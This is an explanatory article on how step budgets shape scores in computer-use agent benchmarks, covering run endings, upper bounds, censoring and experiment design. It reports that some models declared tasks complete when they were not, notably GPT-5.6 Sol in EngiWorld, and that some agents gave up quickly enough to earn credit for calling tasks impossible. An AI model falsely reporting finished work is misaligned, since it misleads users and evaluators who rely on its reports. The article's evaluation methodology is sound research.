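# Telling step-budget limits from capability limits in computer-use agent evaluations

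## What is a step budget, and how can a run end?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as editing a photo or filing an expense claim. The agent attempts each task on a test machine, and a program or a second AI model marks the result. Nearly every benchmark has a step budget, or cap, which is the largest number of steps the agent may take in one run. The run stops at the cap, whether or not the agent has finished the task.

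A failed run can therefore mean either that the agent was unable to do the task and would have failed however long it ran (a capability limit), or that it was on its way to finishing when the evaluator stopped it (a budget limit). A budget limit can be fixed with more time and money, while a capability limit requires a better agent, but a plain success rate counts both as failures. To separate them, readers first need to know what counts as a step and how each run ended, details that reports of benchmark scores often omit.

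### The loop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, set out the loop that later benchmarks have largely kept. The software around the model, known as the harness, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction. The model replies with an action written as a short piece of code, such as a click at certain coordinates or a key combination. The harness carries out the action on a virtual machine, takes a new screenshot and sends that back, usually with some record of what came before. One pass through this loop is one step.

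An agent that knows GIMP, a free image editor, might need five steps to reduce the brightness of a photo that is already open. In the first step, it sees the photo and clicks the Colors menu. In the second, it sees the open menu and clicks the brightness entry. In the third, it sees a dialog box and types a lower value, and in the fourth it clicks OK. The fifth screenshot shows a darker photo, so the agent replies with a special action, DONE, and a script checks the resulting image.

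One of the agents that Xie and colleagues tested did not know which menu to open. It tried menus at random until it had used up its steps. That run ended at the cap, although the trouble was plainly ignorance of GIMP and not a shortage of time. (Then again, with thirty more tries it might have stumbled on the right menu.)

### Steps are not a common currency

A step is one pass of the loop, but agents differ in how many actions they take per pass. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) counted the actions in each model call in *Odysseys*, a benchmark of 200 long web tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per call and once sent 24 together, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 always sent one. Under the same 100-step cap, GPT-5.4 could therefore take about 200 actions and Opus 4.6 could take 100. The drawback of batching is that the agent carries out the later actions without a fresh look at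 the screen.

A model's step count can also change with the harness settings. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor benchmark with much longer tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 steps per task when the harness accepted one tool call per step. When the harness accepted several, the model averaged 103 steps but made 481.8 tool calls, two and a half times as many as before. Comparing agents by steps therefore requires knowing which setting produced each number. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), which reprints scores from that benchmark beside its own, warns that GPT-5.5 batches its actions while the reprinted Claude figures come from single-action runs.

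Counting actions instead of steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because an action in OSWorld is Python code and may contain a loop. Jang and colleagues observed GPT-5.4 pack a whole table into a single action and paste it into a spreadsheet, which could take an agent working cell by cell dozens of steps. Model calls aren't a more consistent unit either. Within one step, the open-source agent Agent S2 calls one model to plan, another to find the screen coordinates, and then a model again to reflect on the result.

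*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measures how many steps each of the 369 OSWorld tasks needs. Two graduate students wrote down the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each task and checked it by carrying it out. They then grouped together any actions a person could perform from a single view of the screen. Tasks in GIMP needed 4.6 actions on average, or 3.2 groups. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc needed 13.6 actions but only 5.9 groups, because the cells stay in place while one types into them. In the email program Thunderbird, grouping only reduced the average from 9.6 to 8.8. By this measure, even the leading agents of early 2025 took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the tasks required.

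### How runs end

The cap is only one of several ways for a run to stop.

| Ending | Who or what stops the run | Usual scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent declares the task done | The agent | Credit if the work passes the check |
| Agent declares the task impossible | The agent | Credit only if the task really is impossible |
| Agent returns no further action | The agent | Credit for whatever the work so far earns |
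| Step cap | The evaluator | Credit for whatever the work so far earns |
| Time or cost limit | The evaluator | As for the step cap |
| Crash of an application or the machine | Neither | Failure, unless the evaluator reruns the task |

The first three are self-ended runs. A larger budget doesn't help when an agent wrongly declares the task finished, because the agent would stop at the same point.

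Declaring a task impossible is sometimes the right answer. OSWorld includes 30 tasks that nobody can complete, mostly because they require features that the software has dropped or never had, and an agent earns credit on these by replying FAIL. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents earned this credit undeservedly because they gave up so readily. In OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), the sample OSWorld prompt tells the agent that it may stop and state that the task is infeasible, while the prompts for another benchmark, WebArena, tell it to keep going if it has not found the answer. Such instructions can move runs from one row of the table to another with no change in the model.

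A run can also end when the model returns an empty action. On four of the seven Odysseys tasks where GPT-5.4 scored zero, it wrote a long, correct plan, took at most a few steps, and then returned an action with nothing in it, which the harness treated as the end of the run. All four runs ended far below the step cap.

A run can also use its whole budget and pass. Abhyankar and colleagues describe a task that asked Agent S2 to create a new user account with access to a single folder. The agent succeeded, but it took all 50 of its permitted steps and more than 40 minutes. Careful evaluators therefore record both whether a run reached the cap and whether it failed.

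Evaluators should count crashes separately from other failures, because a crash may reveal nothing about the agent. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists an environment failure, such as an application crash, as one of three ways for an OSWorld run to stop, and treats a task as successful only if the checking script returns a positive signal. A run that crashes midway therefore counts as an ordinary failure. Time limits cause a similar problem. Xie and colleagues found that slow responses could make a task time out before the agent had used all its steps.

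Published results seldom give the number of runs in each row, but other figures sometimes give a rough picture. Abhyankar and colleagues penalised each failed run by the share of the budget it had used, and averaged the penalty over all tasks. Dividing that average by the failure rate gives the share of the budget that a typical failed run used. Two of their agents had a cap of 50 steps. For UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model from ByteDance, the penalty was 0.16 and the failure rate 75.4%, so its failed runs used about 21% of the budget, or 11 steps. For Agent S2 running on Claude 3.7, the same calculation gives 64%, or 32 steps. Most of UI-TARS-72B-DPO's failed runs must therefore have ended well short of the cap. Many of Agent S2's may have reached it, but we can't tell how many from an average.

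### All or nothing, or part marks

Binary completion counts a task as complete only if the agent has met every requirement. A partial score is the share of requirements it has met. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, uses both measures for OSWorld 2.0, where tasks have about 27 weighted checkpoints on average. Odysseys also uses both, with an average of 6.1 rubric items per task. Its "perfect" score requires every item, and its "averaged" score gives credit for each item met.

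Partial scores can be much higher than full-completion rates. At 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements in Odysseys but fully completed 44.5% of the tasks. OSWorld 2.0 introduced partial credit because a binary score gives zero both to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that does most of the work but fails a final check. The original OSWorld's scripts could already award a fraction of a point. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), in which the benchmark's maintainers, XLANG Lab, announced a repaired version, reports changing a document check from pass or fail to a scale from 0 to 1.

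When an agent hits the cap, its score also depends on what the grader checks. OSWorld's scripts inspect the final state of the machine. The Odysseys judge, an AI model, reads the full list of actions and every screenshot, so a page that the agent found at step 20 can still earn credit at step 100. Neither kind of partial score measures how many more steps the task needs. An agent that has met five of six requirements may need only three more clicks, or it may be unable to meet the sixth.

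### Why there is a cap at all

Some agents would never stop by themselves, and each step costs money. In Odysseys, a run of 100 steps took Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50. If all 200 tasks ran to the 100-step cap, one pass through the benchmark with one model would cost about $500 and take about 100 hours of machine time. Longer tasks cost more. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 in its best-scoring setting cost roughly $72 per task, or about $7,800 for all 108 tasks.

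Late steps also tend to take longer than early ones. Many harnesses send the model the run's history at every step, so the prompt grows, and Abhyankar and colleagues found that a step late in a run could take three times as long as one at the start. Doubling the step cap can therefore more than double the waiting time for runs that use the extra steps. Newer models have reduced these times somewhat. In latency simulations on OSWorld 2.0 that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra, the model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

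Step budgets affect the fairness of comparisons as well as cost. An agent with 200 steps has more chances to recover from a mistake than one with 50, so a leaderboard needs either a common cap or a column showing each entry's cap.

### From 15 steps to 500

In 2024 Xie and colleagues gave their agents 15 steps, which they described as "enough for most tasks". The hand-made trajectories in OSWorld-Human support this on average for an agent that takes no unnecessary steps, but the cap was tight for the agents that existed then. Spreadsheet tasks that need an average of 13.6 actions would take about 19 steps for an agent that uses 1.4 times as many steps as necessary, the low end of the range that Abhyankar and colleagues measured.

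Step budgets soon grew, but by different amounts. In January 2025, OpenAI's default maximum was 200 steps. The next month, Claude 3.7 took first place on OSWorld with 28% at 100 steps. Three weeks later, Agent S2, which ran the same model in a different harness, reached 34.5% at 50 steps. In July 2025, XLANG Lab relaunched the benchmark as OSWorld-Verified, with fixes for about 300 reported problems, and ran models under several caps, mainly 15, 50 and 100 steps. The choice of cap could greatly affect scores; OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 9.1% at 15 steps and 23.0% at 100.

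A cap of 100 steps has since become the norm among the top-scoring entries. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of August 7, 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks at 100 steps and Claude Opus 5 completed 83.4%. An Intelligence Indeed agent framework that can also write code to act on the machine led the full leaderboard with 90.2%. The people Xie and colleagues recruited in 2024 completed about 72% of the tasks in the original version. Most tasks need between 5 and 14 actions, so a 100-step cap probably causes few of the remaining failures of models this strong.

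In benchmarks of long tasks, however, it is again hard to know what a failure at the step cap means. Odysseys started with a cap of 100 steps and later tried 200. OSWorld 2.0, where a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, allows 500 steps in its main results.

### Two failures at step 100

One Odysseys task asks for a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York knee surgeons, with each surgeon's profile page left open in its own tab. Suppose two agents fail it at step 100. The first has entered five surgeons correctly and is reading the page of a sixth. The second has been switching among the same four tabs since step 30. Jang and colleagues saw the first pattern, steady but unfinished work, in Opus 4.6 and the second, aimless activity, in Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. What records would an evaluator need to distinguish the two agents?

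Both runs have a binary score of zero and no steps left. A note that each run hit the cap separates them from runs in which the agent gave up early, but not from each other. The partial score may not separate them either, because five surgeons do not satisfy a requirement for ten. The list of actions and the screenshots show whether the spreadsheet was still growing when the run stopped. The Odysseys judge already works from these records, and XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site publishes the trajectories of its verified runs. In this example, the records would show that the first agent was still making progress at step 100, but only a longer run could show whether it would have reached ten surgeons.

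## How much could extra steps add at most?

Before paying for longer runs, an evaluator can calculate the highest success rate they could produce. This requires only a record of how each run ended and whether it succeeded. The optimistic upper bound is the success rate if every unsuccessful run that hit the step limit would have succeeded with more steps.

### The calculation

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks once each with a budget of B steps. It completes the task in s runs, uses all B steps without completing it in c runs, and ends the run itself without completing it in f runs, for example by declaring an unfinished task done. Every run belongs to exactly one of these groups, so s + c + f = N.

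The success rate at budget B is s/N. More steps can't rescue the f self-ended failures. The c capped runs might all succeed with more steps, or none of them might. The highest success rate that extra steps could produce is therefore

(s + c)/N = 1 − f/N

and the most they could add is c/N. This holds whether the evaluator allows ten more steps or ten thousand.

The evaluator has to check for success before checking for the cap, because adding every run that hit the cap to the successes double-counts any that passed. When Jang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 200 steps on Odysseys, it completed 153 of the 200 tasks and 29 runs hit the cap. Adding the two gives 91%, but their bound is 86%, which implies that ten of the 29 runs had already met every requirement. *γ-Scape* (2026), a benchmark for simulated mobile robots, explicitly counts a run as a success if the agent succeeds at the same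 moment as it reaches a limit.

Crashed runs fit none of the three groups. *γ-Scape* replaces invalid runs until every pairing of system and task has three valid results. An evaluator who can't do that should count crashed runs in c, since they too might have succeeded. This loosens the bound.

### Continuing the same runs

Suppose the evaluator resumes the capped runs where they stopped, with a larger budget. Each one will succeed, end itself in failure, or reach the new cap. The numbers of successes and self-ended failures can't decrease, so the success rate s/N can't fall and the upper bound 1 − f/N can't rise. The gap between them is the share of runs still capped without success. Once that share reaches zero, the two figures are equal and more steps can't change the score.

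This assumes that once an agent completes a task, the evaluator counts it as a success at every larger budget. An agent that finishes a spreadsheet by step 100 but doesn't declare it done might overwrite it at step 130. If the benchmark checks only the final state of the machine, the success rate could then fall as the budget grows. Recording whether the agent completed the task at any point within each budget avoids this problem. The upper bound can't rise in either case.

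### Three invented agents

Three agents attempt the same 100 tasks under the same cap.

| Agent | Succeeded (s) | Capped without success (c) | Self-ended failure (f) | Success rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 5 | 75 | 20% | 25% |
| B | 20 | 70 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| C | 85 | 5 | 10 | 85% | 90% |

Agents A and B would tie on a leaderboard at 20%, but unlimited steps would raise agent A's score to 25% at most, because it ended 75 of its 80 failed runs itself. Improving its score much further would require a different model or harness. With unlimited steps, agent B could score anywhere from 20% to 90%. Agent C has the same upper bound as agent B, but it has already completed 85 tasks, compared with agent B's 20.

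The counts are enough to tell whether the budget is the main cause of failure for agent A, but not for agent B. Suppose the evaluator doubles agent B's budget. If 40 of the 70 capped runs then succeed, 20 fail and 10 reach the new cap, success is 60% with an upper bound of 70%, and the old cap was clearly the main cause of failure. If instead 2 succeed, 8 fail and 60 reach the new cap, success is 22% with an upper bound of 82%, and the evaluator knows little more than before. Both outcomes are consistent with the original 70 capped runs. A small c can therefore rule out the budget as the main cause of failure, but when c is large, the evaluator has to extend the runs to find out.

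Whether c is small depends on what it is compared with. Agents A and C both have five capped runs, so neither can gain more than five points. Those five runs are 6% of agent A's failures but a third of agent C's 15. To show that the cap didn't cause most of an agent's failures, an evaluator needs c to be smaller than f, and a low c/N alone doesn't guarantee that.

Real agents differ about as much as these invented ones. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) reports tests of four models under a 100-step limit with the same software interface, CUA Driver. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 148 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 29 per run, Grok 4.7 on 27, and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. Opus 5.5's upper bound therefore equals its success rate, and a larger step budget would not raise its score. Gemini 3.8 Flash might have gained a lot from more steps. The number of capped runs also depends on the harness. With an interface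 that combines code, structured descriptions of on-screen controls and screenshots, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 93 tasks instead of 148.

*DetourBench* (2026) is an extreme case of agent B's position. Its agents look through a set of resources before making a decision, and each task has a budget of 1.5 times the shortest possible route, so a task that needs at least 12 steps allows 18. Of 99 failures, 95 used up the budget. Only 7.6% of the steps were duplicate or invalid requests, so the agents were mostly looking at new material, and more steps might have helped. But *DetourBench* didn't vary the multiplier, so more steps might fix nearly all of the failures or hardly any.

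### Capped runs as censored data

An agent run that reaches its step cap without succeeding is a right-censored observation, and a failed run that the agent ended itself is a competing event. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* (Donoghoe and Gebski, 2017) explains both terms for medical studies. An observation is right-censored when researchers know that an event had not happened by a certain time but can't follow the person any further. A cancer patient who hasn't relapsed when a five-year study ends is one example. A competing event prevents the event of interest or fundamentally changes its probability. In the paper's example, a patient who dies from a transplant can no longer relapse.

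Treating self-ended failures as censored can greatly inflate the estimated success rate. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to estimate how many people will eventually experience an event, assumes that censored people have the same prospects as those still under observation. Suppose agent A ends its 75 failed runs within the first ten steps and achieves its 20 successes later. An analyst who treated those 75 failures as censored would drop them after step ten, observe that 20 of the remaining 25 runs succeeded, and estimate a success rate of 80%, when the correct figure is 20% of all 100 runs. Analysts can avoid this error by keeping self-ended failures in the denominator, as Donoghoe and Gebski do with the cumulative incidence function, the probability that the event of interest happens by a given time and before any competing event. If every run has the same cap, this is the share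 of tasks the agent has completed at each budget up to the cap.

Computer scientists adopted censoring well before language-model agents existed. Programs that solve logic puzzles may take milliseconds on one problem and weeks on another of the same size, so researchers stop them at a cutoff. *SATzilla* (2011) recommends treating the cutoff as a lower bound on a stopped run's true running time, instead of discarding the run or recording it as finished at the cutoff. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied right-censoring to agents that were still running at the end of a 20-step episode.

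Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, study how to grade an agent's running forecasts of its own success, and they need to decide what to do when a run stops before its outcome is known. Their solution uses a quantity q, the probability that the run would succeed if it continued. The same quantity gives a formula for the success rate one should expect if all the capped runs continued to an end:

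(s + q₁ + q₂ + … + q_c)/N

where each q belongs to one capped run. Setting every q to 1 gives the optimistic upper bound. Setting every q to 0 gives the ordinary success rate. Raghu and colleagues call the zero setting a "pessimistic" approximation and use it only when they have no estimate of q. Anyone who reports a plain success rate as a measure of what an agent could eventually do makes the same approximation, usually without mentioning it. One could estimate q by continuing many times from the point where a run stopped and counting the successes.

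### Bounds for missing outcomes

Economists have a general method for cases where nothing is known about q. Manski (2026) derives it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* by splitting a population into people with observed outcomes and people with missing ones. The overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size. Researchers can calculate the observed group's rate and both groups' sizes from the data, but the missing group's rate could be anything from 0 to 1. So the overall rate must lie within an interval whose width is the share of missing outcomes.

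For agents, the observed group is the s + f runs with a known outcome, which contribute s/N to the overall success rate. The missing group contributes between 0 and c/N, so the overall rate lies between s/N and (s + c)/N, the same interval as before. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that economists call such limits "worst case bounds" because they require no assumptions about the missing outcomes and therefore cover every value consistent with the data.

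The idea goes back at least to 1954, when the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of people who don't answer surveys. According to Manski, Cochran later played the proposal down because the resulting margins were too large to be useful. Evaluators with results like agent B's may also find an interval from 20% to 90% too wide to be useful.

Adding similar tasks won't narrow the interval. If the benchmark had 10,000 of them, agent B would have about 7,000 capped runs, and the interval would be just as wide. As Manski points out, a larger sample brings in more missing outcomes along with the new observations. A larger benchmark reduces only the sampling error in the interval's two endpoints.

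If the capped runs would have succeeded as often as the others, Agent B's eventual success rate would be 67%, because it succeeded in 20 of the 30 runs with known outcomes. Manski considers assumptions of this kind rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. This one looks especially doubtful because an agent is more likely to reach the cap on tasks that are long or that it finds difficult. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

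### When the bound can fail

The upper bound holds regardless of how many capped runs would succeed, but it depends on how the evaluator carries out the extension.

The bound applies to the same runs, continued from where they stopped. If the evaluator instead restarts them with a larger cap, some of the old self-ended failures may succeed by luck, because agents vary from one attempt to the next. Agent A might end 70 runs in failure on its second attempt instead of 75. Its success rate could then reach 30%, above the bound of 25%, even though the extra steps didn't cause the difference. Over many repeats this luck averages out, if the agent behaves the same way up to the old cap.

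The bound may be too low if the harness tells the agent how many steps remain, because a larger budget can then change the agent's behaviour from the first step. For example, an agent might submit a half-finished report at step 95 because it has only five steps left. The evaluator would record a self-ended failure, although a larger budget would have prevented it. Grading errors can also make the bound too low, since a grader that wrongly fails finished work inflates f.

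The rule for stopping runs also matters when estimating q. Raghu and colleagues assume that the stopping point gives no extra information about how the run would have ended. A fixed step budget satisfies this assumption, but a monitor that stops runs because they look hopeless violates it. If the evaluator counted those runs in c, the upper bound would still be valid but even more optimistic than usual.

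### EngiWorld's counts

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the calculation to current models. The benchmark tests whether agents can use 26 professional engineering programs to produce things such as machine parts, circuit boards and building models. Seven models each attempted 306 tasks, 148 through a graphical interface and 158 through a command line. The usual cap was 200 steps for graphical tasks and 100 for command-line tasks, with larger budgets for some of the longer workflows. Every run also had a five-hour time limit.

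Gao and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it scored zero and recorded how each failure ended, excluding seven caused by problems on the evaluators' side. The step cap ended 471 of the 851 failed graphical runs (55%) and 235 of the 655 failed command-line runs (36%).

These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't directly show how much the scores could rise. Capped failures made up 45% of all 1,036 runs on the graphical interface and 21% of all 1,106 runs on the command line. Agents earned at least some credit in about 18% of graphical runs and 41% of command-line runs. Adding the capped failures gives upper bounds of 63% and 62%, so the step cap could in principle account for the whole difference between the two interfaces.

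Gao and colleagues didn't extend any of these runs, so it is unknown whether more steps would have helped. They attribute the capped failures to slow progress and point out that a modelling job takes far more steps with a mouse and keyboard than with a script. That would fit a budget limit, but agents might also be worse at navigating graphical engineering software, however many steps they have.

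The differences between models are just as large. In the table below, the number of runs with some credit is 306 minus the analysed failures. That number can include the seven failures excluded from the analysis, which could inflate a row by up to about two points.

| Model | Some credit | Failed at step cap | Other failures | Share with some credit | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
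| Claude Opus 5 | 139 | 32 | 135 | 45% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 120 | 24 | 162 | 39% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85 | 137 | 84 | 28% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82 | 133 | 91 | 27% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 82 | 131 | 93 | 27% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 76 | 94 | 136 | 25% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 52 | 155 | 99 | 17% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the second-best results and the lowest upper bound. In 162 of its 186 failures, it declared the task complete when it wasn't. Only the other 24 hit the step cap, so the step budget can't be the main reason it fails. The same is true of Claude Opus 5, even counting the nine runs that hit the five-hour limit. The cap ended 59% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's failures, so the step budget could be the main reason it fails. But its high upper bound doesn't show that it would solve many more tasks with extra steps, since any model that seldom stops by itself will have a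 high upper bound.

Another 28 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's failed runs hit the five-hour time limit before the step cap, so more steps alone would not have helped them. With both limits relaxed, the upper bound would be 82%.

Tasks that require several programs show agent B's pattern most clearly. Only 6 of 168 such runs succeeded, and 57% reached the cap despite their larger budgets. In one run that hit the cap, the agent imported a drawing at the wrong scale and corrected the units, but the same error returned after a crash and a second import. The agent spent the rest of its 300 steps trying to prepare the distorted part for a simulation. It might well have kept failing with more steps, but the run still counts towards the upper bound.

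Self-ended failures also need careful interpretation. On one task, Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped after 44 of its 150 steps and failed because a required log file was 478 bytes, 22 bytes under the minimum. More steps would not have changed that result. But when Gao and colleagues gave the model a version of the task that required only the finished design, it passed in 41 steps.

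## How is a budget-extension experiment set up?

Counting the runs that hit the step cap gives an upper bound on the gain from extra steps. To measure the actual gain, an evaluator has to let agents take those steps, in one of two main ways. In retrospective scoring, the evaluator runs the agent once with a large budget and checks what it had completed at earlier points. The alternative is to run the agent afresh under each cap. Apart from chance, the two designs should give the same results if the agent doesn't know its cap. If it does, they can lead to different conclusions about whether more steps help at all.

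### One long run, scored at earlier points

Suppose an evaluator wants the success rate at 50, 100 and 200 steps. The retrospective design works as follows:

1. Run every task once with a cap of 200 steps.
2. Save a copy of the machine's state after each step.
3. Grade the copies after the run, so that the agent never sees a result.
4. Note the first step at which each task passed.

Let Tᵢ be the step of first success on task i, or infinity if the task never passed. With N tasks, success at budget B is

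S(B) = (number of tasks with Tᵢ ≤ B)/N

Suppose six of ten tasks first pass at steps 12, 40, 60, 95, 130 and 180, and the other four never pass. The success rate is then 20% at 50 steps, 40% at 100 and 60% at 200. It can never fall as the budget grows, because a task that passed within 50 steps also passed within 100.

As with continued runs, a larger budget is guaranteed not to lower the score only if a task still counts as solved after the agent first succeeds. In *SceneActBench*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead scored the state of the work at each budget, so their scores can fall as the budget grows. Their agents rebuild 3D scenes from pictures by writing code for the modelling program Blender. The researchers tested eleven model configurations and scored saved checkpoints from 0 to 100 at budgets of 10 to 150 steps.

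The overall score rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between budgets of 10 and 150 steps, depending on the configuration. The order of the configurations also changed as the budget grew, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. The change in score varied even more by task. The average gain was 51.3 points on tasks where agents had to work out where a camera had stood, while results on tasks where they had to animate objects with parts that open and close ranged from a gain of 6.1 points to a loss of 3.0.

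The camera task normally has a cap of 30 steps, and the eleven configurations averaged 26.9 points under it. If the same scores apply at step 30 of the budget curve, at least 24 of the 51.3 points came after the normal cap. Zhao and colleagues don't explain in their budget analysis how they ran agents past the normal caps, which range from 30 to 80 steps. An agent that resumes after its cap may behave differently from one that had 150 steps from the start, especially if it knows about the cap. The prompts for at least four of the five tasks don't mention a step limit, so the difference may be small here.

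### A fresh run under each cap

In the second design, the evaluator resets the machine, starts a new run with a cap of 50 steps, and grades the result when the run ends. They then do the same with caps of 100 and 200. Success at budget B is the share of tasks the agent completed in the runs with cap B.

This curve can fall for two reasons. Agents vary between attempts, so an agent may pass a task at 100 steps and fail it at 200 by chance. A larger budget can also make the result worse if the agent uses the extra steps to keep changing work that was already good. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports this on an electric aircraft design task, where some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

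| | One long run | Fresh runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs per task | One, at the largest cap | One for each cap |
| Maximum steps per task for caps of 50, 100 and 200 | 200 | 350 |
| Limit the agent may plan for | 200 steps throughout | The cap of that run |
| Can measured success fall as the budget grows? | No, if first successes count | Yes |
| What success at 50 steps means | How often a 200-step run had succeeded by step 50 | How often the agent succeeds when it has 50 steps |

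Retrospective scoring takes less compute and gives a success rate at every budget up to the cap. Fresh runs are closer to what a user would experience, because the user also sets a limit before the agent starts.

### When the agent knows its limit

The designs give the same results, apart from chance, if the cap doesn't affect what the agent does before reaching it. But an agent that knows its cap may plan for it. With 200 steps available, it might spend the first 50 reading documents before producing anything. Scoring that run at step 50 would underestimate what the agent could do with a 50-step budget and so exaggerate the benefit of the extra steps.

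The error can also go the other way, as it did in OWE-Bench, a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. Its agents mostly write and run code, and the limits are in hours instead of steps, but the experiments directly test the effect of telling an agent its limit. Scores run from 0 for a baseline, usually the starting solution, to 100 for the estimated best attainable result.

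In fresh runs of the aircraft task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four. No run reached the limit it was given, so the gain came from what Opus did differently when told it had more time. Scoring the eight-hour runs retrospectively at the four-hour mark would probably have shown little benefit from the extra time, because 38 of the 48 had finished by then.

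Cole and colleagues attributed the difference to pacing. Each run allowed twelve test flights, and Opus usually submitted its design soon after the last one. It typically used the twelfth flight after 51 minutes under the four-hour limit and after 79 minutes under the eight-hour limit. With sixteen hours, it spaced its flights about four times as far apart as with eight and gained another 10.8 points. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

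On four other tasks, Opus read its deadline in the first or second step. It stopped when it judged that too little time remained to make and fully check another change. In one run, it stopped with 23 minutes left because there was "not enough time for another change plus a full validation run".

The two designs can agree even when the agent knows its limit. On two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory, runs given half the usual time finished with about the same score as full-length runs had at their halfway point. Cole and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests, but it suggests that on some tasks a shorter limit only makes the run shorter.

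### Gains without capped runs

Cole and colleagues also ran six models on all 26 tasks under eight limits, each double the previous one. The table shows scores at four of these limits, which are given as fractions of the full limit.

| Model | 1/128 | 1/8 | 1/2 | Full | Runs stopped by the limit at 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 22.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 14% |
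| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 1% |

When given half the full time limit, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 ended every run before time ran out, so extending those runs would have added nothing. But in new runs with twice the time, Fable 5.2 gained 11.1 points and Opus 5.5 gained 10.0. The fact that no runs hit the limit therefore rules out a budget limit only if the agent doesn't adjust its work to the time allowed.

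The models' ranking changed here too. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.2 by more than five points at an eighth of the full limit but trailed it by ten at the full limit. The two GPT models worked almost until time ran out, which helped when time was short. The two Claude models stopped on their own at roughly the same fraction of any limit, but gained more from each doubling as the limits grew.

### What harnesses reveal about the budget

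Harnesses differ in how much information they give the agent about its budget. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes openJiuwen, a Huawei harness that scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified with Claude Opus 5. Before every model call, openJiuwen shows the agent how many of the run's 100 mouse, keyboard and window actions remain, so that it can save and export its work before the budget runs out. This notice could raise the score even with the same budget, because a finished but unsaved document may fail the check.

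With the budget notice, 2 of 93 runs on tasks involving several applications reached the cap. Yu and colleagues then removed the notice and four other signals, such as reminders to save. Without these signals, 3 runs reached the cap when the agent could see all its past screenshots, and 7 did when it could see only the latest one. The researchers attribute part of the increase to the missing notice, but they changed several things at once and ran each version only once, so the notice's own effect is unknown.

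Disclosure of the budget to the agent can vary even within a single study. Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, tested a system in which an expensive lead model hands parts of a task to a cheaper one. The lead could make up to 300 model calls per task on both of their benchmarks. On ViBench, where agents build web applications, the harness showed the lead its limit and a running count every ten steps. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the harness showed it neither the limit nor the count.

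No lead model reached 300 steps on the tasks that Arya and Jain held out for testing. On Terminal-Bench, this is good evidence that a higher cap for the lead would not have changed the results. The evidence from ViBench is weaker, because a model told its limit might have planned a smaller application to fit. The cheaper model had a separate cap of 35 steps per assignment on ViBench and 120 on Terminal-Bench. When it reached that cap, it reported back and the lead continued, so the cheaper model could run out of steps on an assignment even if the lead never reached its own cap.

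The simplest way to avoid these problems is to tell the agent nothing about the cap in any of the runs. If the prompt has to state a limit, the evaluator can compare three groups:

| Group | Limit in the prompt | Cap enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| 2 | 100 steps | 200 steps |
| 3 | 200 steps | 200 steps |

The difference between groups 1 and 2 is the effect of the extra steps, and the difference between groups 2 and 3 is the effect of telling the agent about them.

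### What has to stay the same

Ideally, only the step cap changes, while the tasks, model, prompt, reasoning effort, rule for how much history the model sees, and time limit stay the same. In practice, some of these change unnoticed or start to matter only in longer runs.

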